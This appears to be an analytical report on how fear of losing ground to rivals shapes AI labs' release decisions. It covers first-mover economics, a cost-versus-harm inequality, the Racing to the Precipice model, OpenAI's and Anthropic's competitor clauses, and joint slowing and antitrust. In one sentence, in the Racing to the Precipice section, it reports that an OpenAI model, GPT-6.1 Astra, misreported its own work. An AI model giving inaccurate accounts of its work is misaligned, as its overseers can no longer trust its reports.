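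The first company to release a product can take scarce assets before its rivals do. The obvious one for AI labs is computing power, but labs reserve it years ahead and would not lose it by releasing a model six weeks late. Lieberman also counts a place in customers' minds as a scarce asset. ChatGPT has such a place, since many people know its name better than OpenAI's. But Lieberman warned that taking scarce assets early seldom gives a large advantage in practice.

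Switching costs are low for most businesses, which pay for what they use and often have several suppliers. They are higher for companies that have built a model into their own software and for people who are used to one chatbot. Switching costs protect whichever company already has the customer, so a company loses more by being late with a first product than with a new version. Anthropic had no users when it held Claude back in 2022. OpenAI had hundreds of millions when it delayed Astra, and their habits worked in its favour.

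Network effects are weak for chatbots because most people use them alone, though software developers may prefer to build tools for the most popular one.

Companies that enter later also have advantages. The pioneer pays to teach customers about the product and find out which designs work, and its competitors can use the results. Lieberman thinks established companies often do best by following quickly, because they already have marketing and distribution, while a start-up's best option may be to go first. The experiences of Google and Anthropic fit this view, because Google could put a late chatbot on Android phones and Anthropic did not have that option.

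### How fast the market changes

In *The role of environmental dynamics in building a first mover advantage theory*, Suarez and Lanzolla (2007) argue that first-mover advantages depend on how fast the technology and the market change. According to UCLA Anderson Review, they found that pioneers were more likely to thrive when the market developed slowly and there were no major technical advances. A 2016 study by Lanzolla and two colleagues supported this with data on European mobile phone companies. The pioneers of 2G networks had larger market shares and profits than their competitors, but lost both advantages when 3G arrived.

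Technology and demand both change quickly in AI, so an early release should bring little lasting advantage. This has held in the business market, where OpenAI's share of usage halved between 2023 and late 2025, and developers later moved quickly to Google's new models. Lieberman and Montgomery observed in *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (2012) that competitors already seemed to be imitating and replacing products faster than in earlier decades.

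Rapid change also makes each week of delay more expensive. A growing market has many new customers who have no supplier yet and little reason to wait for a late product. So a lab may lose more sales per week than a manufacturer in a slower-changing industry, but have a better chance of winning customers back with its next product.

It may be too early to tell whether ChatGPT's lasting lead among consumers is an exception. In product categories that began after World War II, pioneers led for a median of five years, and ChatGPT has led for four. OpenAI has also kept replacing the models behind it, much as Golder and Tellis describe Gillette staying ahead in razors by releasing new products even when they took sales from its old ones. If the 3G case is a guide, ChatGPT is most at risk when people move to a new kind of product, such as agents that do whole tasks. OpenAI could lose more by being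 late with that product than by being late with another model for its chatbot.

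## How fear of the penalty enters release decisions

Managers must decide whether to delay a model before anyone can know what the delay will cost, so they act on the penalty they expect. If they overestimate it, they will release some models that their own company would have made more money by delaying.

### The decision as an inequality

Suppose tests on a finished model turn up a red flag, and the lab can either release the model now or hold it while staff fix the problem. A lab that considers only its own business releases the model when

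$$C > p f H$$

The managers expect the delay to lose the lab revenue, customers, capital, staff and research time worth $C$ in total. Releasing now has a chance $p$ of causing an incident that waiting would have prevented. Such an incident would do harm worth $H$ in money, and a fraction $f$ of that harm would fall on the lab, for example through lawsuits and lost customers. Waiting therefore saves the lab $pfH$ on average, so the commercial penalty for delay is $C - pfH$. The lab releases whenever it expects this penalty to be positive.

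Suppose an incident would do $200 billion of harm, $80 billion of it to the lab. Delaying the release would cost the lab $1 billion, but its managers believe it would cost $3 billion.

| Chance of an incident | Expected harm to the lab | Best choice for the lab | What its managers choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.8bn | release | release |
| 2% | $1.6bn | wait | release |
| 4% | $3.2bn | wait | wait |

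The mistake changes the decision only when the chance of an incident is between 1.25 and 3.75 percent. At 2 percent, releasing the model saves the lab $1 billion but has an expected cost to it of $1.6 billion, a net loss of $0.6 billion, and everyone else bears another $2.4 billion of expected harm. Fear of the penalty therefore matters most when warnings are moderate and a reasonable manager could go either way.

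At 1 percent, better estimates would not change the lab's decision, because the lab is right that releasing is good for its business, even though the expected harm to everyone is $2 billion, twice what the lab saves by not waiting. It would wait only if it gave weight to harm that falls on others, as a public benefit corporation like Anthropic may, if the law made it pay for more of that harm, or if waiting became cheaper.

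Managers can easily keep overestimating the penalty for delay, because a lab that releases on time never finds out what a delay would have cost. Sales lost to a rival also show up in the accounts within weeks, while the accounts don't record incidents that a delay prevented. Managers can also underestimate the penalty. Nobody at Anthropic in 2022 seems to have foreseen how many people would use the first popular chatbot.

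### Racing to the Precipice

How much a lab expects to lose by waiting depends on what it thinks its rivals will do. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill between 0 and a maximum $\mu$, and then chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

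A team values winning safely at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe victory at $1 - e$, where $e$ is enmity. A team with $e = 0$ does not mind who wins, while one with $e = 1$ thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. If the $n$ teams know nothing about anyone's skill, including their own, each chooses

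$$s = \min\left(1, \frac{\mu}{ne}\right)$$

Safety falls as the number of teams or the enmity between them grows. It also falls when $\mu$ is small, because teams of similar skill can only win by taking more risk. With $\mu = 1$ and $e = 0.5$, two teams would both be fully safe, but five teams would each choose a safety level of 0.4, which means a 60 percent chance of disaster.

If everyone knows everyone's skill, the result depends on the leader's advantage over the second team, $\Delta$. The second team can overtake by cutting its own safety, but winning with a very unsafe AI may be worse for it than losing to a safe one. It will cut its safety to $(1 - e)s$ at most, where $s$ is the leader's safety, because at that point winning and losing are worth the same to it. This closes a gap of $es$, so the leader stays ahead only if $es$ is no larger than its advantage:

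$$s = \min\left(1, \frac{\Delta}{e}\right)$$

With enmity $e = 0.5$ and a capability advantage of 0.1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. The same two teams would have been fully safe if they had known nothing about each other's capabilities or their own. Armstrong and colleagues found it surprising that information makes the race more dangerous.

In the model, teams correctly estimate what they would lose by being cautious and cut safety anyway, so a lab can act dangerously without misjudging anything. The model may also explain why a lab's lead matters so much in safety policies, because a leader with a large advantage can be safe without falling behind.

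Readers of the paper have proposed several additions, including a government regulator and the possibility that an unsafe AI also works badly, which would give teams a commercial reason to be careful. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model misreported its own work, which supports the second addition.

The model also has only one race and one winner. Real labs compete through a series of releases, and the lead in capability changed hands 17 times in little more than two years. A lab that comes second in March can come first in June, so the model probably exaggerates the pressure on an ordinary release. It would fit much better if one lab could use its lead to build AI that improves itself too fast for other labs to catch up. However, every team in the model bears all the harm from a disaster. A real lab bears only the fraction $f$, so it has more reason to take risks than a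 team in the model does.

### OpenAI's clause on rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the safety policy that sets its High and Critical levels. If a rival "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards", OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". The policy requires that OpenAI first "rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has actually changed", tell the public that it is changing its requirements, judge that the change adds little to the overall danger of serious harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger, presumably than the rival's.

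The condition about overall risk is the weakest because it becomes easier to meet the worse the rival behaves. If criminals can already get hacking help from one unguarded model, a second adds less danger than the first did. In the inequality, the rival's release lowers $p$, the chance that waiting prevents an incident. OpenAI's reasoning is sound but incomplete. If every lab adopted the same clause, one careless release could lower the standards of all of them, though the promise to stay more protective than the rival would limit how far they fall.

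Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats to humanity's survival. OpenAI did not mention lost sales as a reason for the clause, but the clause would still shorten delays right after a competitor's release.

### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

Anthropic's earlier policy committed it not to train or release a model without adequate safeguards, whatever other labs did. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, replaced that commitment with promises that depend on what competitors do.

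| Situation | Condition | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic leads | It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model" | To delay until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
| Competitors are careful | It has "strong evidence" that all competitors with such a model, or close to one, "are able to make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained" | To delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs |
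| One competitor has a better safeguard | Anthropic could adopt the safeguard at similar or lower cost | To make "a significant effort" to match it, though it "will not necessarily delay AI development and deployment" |

Anthropic's promise to delay covers only highly capable models, roughly those that could make AI progress twice as fast as it was between 2018 and 2024. The promise does not apply when competitors are close behind and one of them is careless, which is when a lab most fears the penalty. Anthropic did not say how long a lead must be to count as significant. If three months is enough, a six-week hold is possible, but a lab with the median lead of about seven weeks might never have to wait.

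Anthropic explained the change as a collective action problem, in which companies that each act sensibly produce a bad result for all. If careful labs paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for, so it gave up the pledge because of a loss it expected, before any competitor had taken advantage of a pause.

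The argument is reasonable if a pausing lab would fall far behind, but a lab that falls behind by six weeks can still do safety research and influence regulators. The argument is therefore much stronger against an open-ended pause, which the old pledge could have required, than against a short one.

According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic thought its old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous threshold, because the declaration could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. Fear of the penalty can therefore affect how staff interpret an ambiguous test, before there is any clear warning sign. Anthropic (2026) admitted in February 2026 that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed one of these thresholds, and that the judgments were more subjective than it would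 like.

A rule that staff are afraid to trigger gives little protection, which is probably the best argument for the new policy. But the new policy lets managers decide whether Anthropic still has a significant lead. That decision is just as subjective, and managers will have to make it when waiting looks most expensive.

In April Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought a pause appropriate, even if its policy did not require one. It restricted Mythos Preview the same month and put off pretraining its next model in the autumn. The company has still waited at times since dropping the pledge, but outsiders can no longer count on it to do so. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) still includes an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

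### OpenAI's code red and GPT-5.2

In early December 2025, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to OpenAI's staff. He told them to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and to put off other projects, including advertising. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that managers had overruled employees who asked for more time to improve the model.

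Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer and business products, gave a different explanation. She said the company had been working on GPT-5.2 for many months and that the code red had helped with the release but was not the reason for its timing. Both accounts could be true, since a company can work on a model for months and still cut the last few weeks of work.

On the day OpenAI released GPT-5.2, Altman told CNBC that Gemini 3 had affected OpenAI's business less than the company had feared. This is unusually direct evidence of a lab overestimating the threat from a rival. GPT-5.2 was too new to have limited the damage, and ChatGPT kept gaining users that winter. But Gemini 3 had been out for only three weeks, which is a short time to judge its effect, and Gemini's share of web traffic kept rising through 2026.

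The employees reportedly wanted to improve GPT-5.2, and there is no sign that they had found a danger in it. The case therefore shows only that fear of a rival can bring a release forward. Google's release of Bard is better evidence that such fear can lead a company to override a safety warning, since Bloomberg reported that a manager overruled reviewers who thought the chatbot unfit for release.

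### Anthropic's answer to Astra

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and Amodei published his call to slow down on September 12. Days later, a Reuters article in The Standard, citing three unnamed sources, reported that Anthropic was considering a new model to counter OpenAI's momentum. Astra had about 13 percent of the business AI spending that Ramp tracked, and Claude Fable had about 8 percent. Some investors were reconsidering whether Anthropic was still the leading supplier to businesses. Anthropic was also preparing to go public. It released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22.

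Anthropic declined to comment to Reuters. One source said the company was evaluating the model's safety as part of the decision, and nobody has reported an unresolved red flag in Opus 5.5. The sources also described a debate about how much to spend on new models when investors wanted profits sooner, so some of the internal pressure was against release.

In his September essay Amodei wrote that labs "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He defined this as taking enough time to make models safe and having outside evaluators confirm it, not as halting training or technical progress. Anthropic's release of a new model ten days later looks inconsistent with the call to slow down, but it may have met his definition. Outsiders probably had little way to check, because Anthropic had only just promised to let evaluators work inside the company.

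The threat from Astra soon looked smaller, because Anthropic was back ahead of OpenAI in spending on Ramp within a week, probably before Opus 5.5 went on sale. If Anthropic planned Opus 5.5 mainly in response to lost share, it was reacting to a loss that had already begun to reverse.

The timing of Anthropic's later decisions also fits a fear of the penalty. It released Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 before its shares started trading on November 19. Eleven days later, with $81 billion of new money, it announced its hold on general releases. A company that needs to impress investors has more to lose by waiting than one that already has their money. But Anthropic had also held back Mythos Preview in the spring, months before the listing, so the listing can't explain all of its caution.

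### Slowing down together

A lab loses less by waiting if its competitors wait too, because its customers then have nothing newer to switch to. In the earlier example, the true cost of the hold was $1 billion. Suppose $0.8 billion of that came from customers leaving for rivals. If every lab waited, the cost would fall to $0.2 billion. A lab facing a 1 percent chance of an incident would then wait, because its expected harm of $0.8 billion exceeds that cost. It would still wait if its managers thought the cost was three times as high, or $0.6 billion.

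Staff at AI companies published a letter on pacing the frontier in July 2026, and Amodei linked to it in his September essay. Support from employees presumably makes it easier for a lab to slow down, because managers have less reason to fear that researchers will leave. Amodei argued that coordination would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He proposed three steps:

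1. Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

The evaluators matter commercially as well as for safety. Once every lab has agreed to wait, a lab that secretly goes ahead gains the customers the others are giving up, so each has a reason to cheat and to suspect the rest. Evaluators could confirm to each lab that its rivals are waiting. Anthropic committed to using evaluators without waiting for other labs, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. He also said that his company did not need an antitrust exemption or new legislation before addressing AI safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

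### Whether joint slowing is a cartel

Competitors who agree to sell less, or to improve their products more slowly, can break antitrust law. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by a US law firm, warns that a pacing agreement could count as a restriction on output or innovation under the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels. An existing law that protects some joint research would only partly protect such an agreement.

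CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports that four paying subscribers have sued the companies, accusing them of agreeing on September 12 to slow down, the day rival executives endorsed Amodei's essay. They argue that the deal makes their subscriptions less valuable. Public statements of support are weak evidence of a binding agreement, and Google and OpenAI released several new models that autumn.

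Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the US government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption. By "moat-digging", the administration meant that they were trying to protect themselves from competition. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse.

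The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* makes the familiar complaint that such rules favour rich, established labs over newcomers. It also questions the evaluators' independence. One evaluator, METR, receives funding from the foundation Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister. Anthropic is also paying another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years.

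The cartel objection is partly right, because joint slowing, like a cartel, leaves customers without an alternative, so the labs lose less by waiting. Customers get better models later and may pay higher prices, but unlike a cartel's customers, they also get some protection from an incident. An agreement limited to dangerous models and safety tests would keep most of that protection, while one that covered every release or set prices would mostly benefit the labs. A narrow waiver is therefore much easier to defend than a broad exemption.

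Legislation would avoid the antitrust problem, because labs that obey the same law have not made a deal with each other. It would also bind labs that don't want to cooperate. In November Amodei outlined a possible law covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing. WPXI reports that it would block the training or release of models above certain capability levels unless safety and security improved to match. But a law would still face the complaint that rules favour big companies, and it needs support from a government that has so far resisted slowing down.

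### Labs outside the agreement

No American agreement or law would bind Chinese labs. The Los Angeles Times lists the White House's wish to stay ahead of China among the main obstacles to a slowdown. Amodei shares some of that concern, writing in November that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build powerful AI first. In the terms of *Racing to the Precipice*, enmity between the two countries is high. The safety a leader can maintain in that paper's model equals its lead divided by enmity, so American labs need a longer lead over Chinese labs than over each other to be equally careful.

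American labs do have a longer lead over Chinese labs, 6 to 12 months by Amodei's estimate. He thinks slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up "relatively little strategic advantage". Whether he is right depends on how long the slowdown lasts. If American labs worked at half speed for a year while Chinese labs kept going at the old American pace, the gap would shrink by six months, which is the whole lead at the low end of his range. A joint six-week hold would use up at most a quarter of the lead.

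Chinese labs would also gain few customers from a short delay. Their models are already popular with developers, yet by the summer of 2026 they had not visibly hurt the American labs' adoption among Ramp's customers. Businesses that choose Chinese models mostly want a low price, which they can get whether or not the American labs delay a release. A long delay would be riskier, because cheap models that keep improving would eventually be good enough for the programming work that earns the American labs most of their revenue.

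China might also agree to some limits on AI. Amodei thinks the most feasible agreement is a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release would be harder to agree on, and a speed limit on self-improving AI harder still. The White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline doesn't slow Chinese labs, but a government that learns of a serious incident abroad may find it easier to justify a delay at home.
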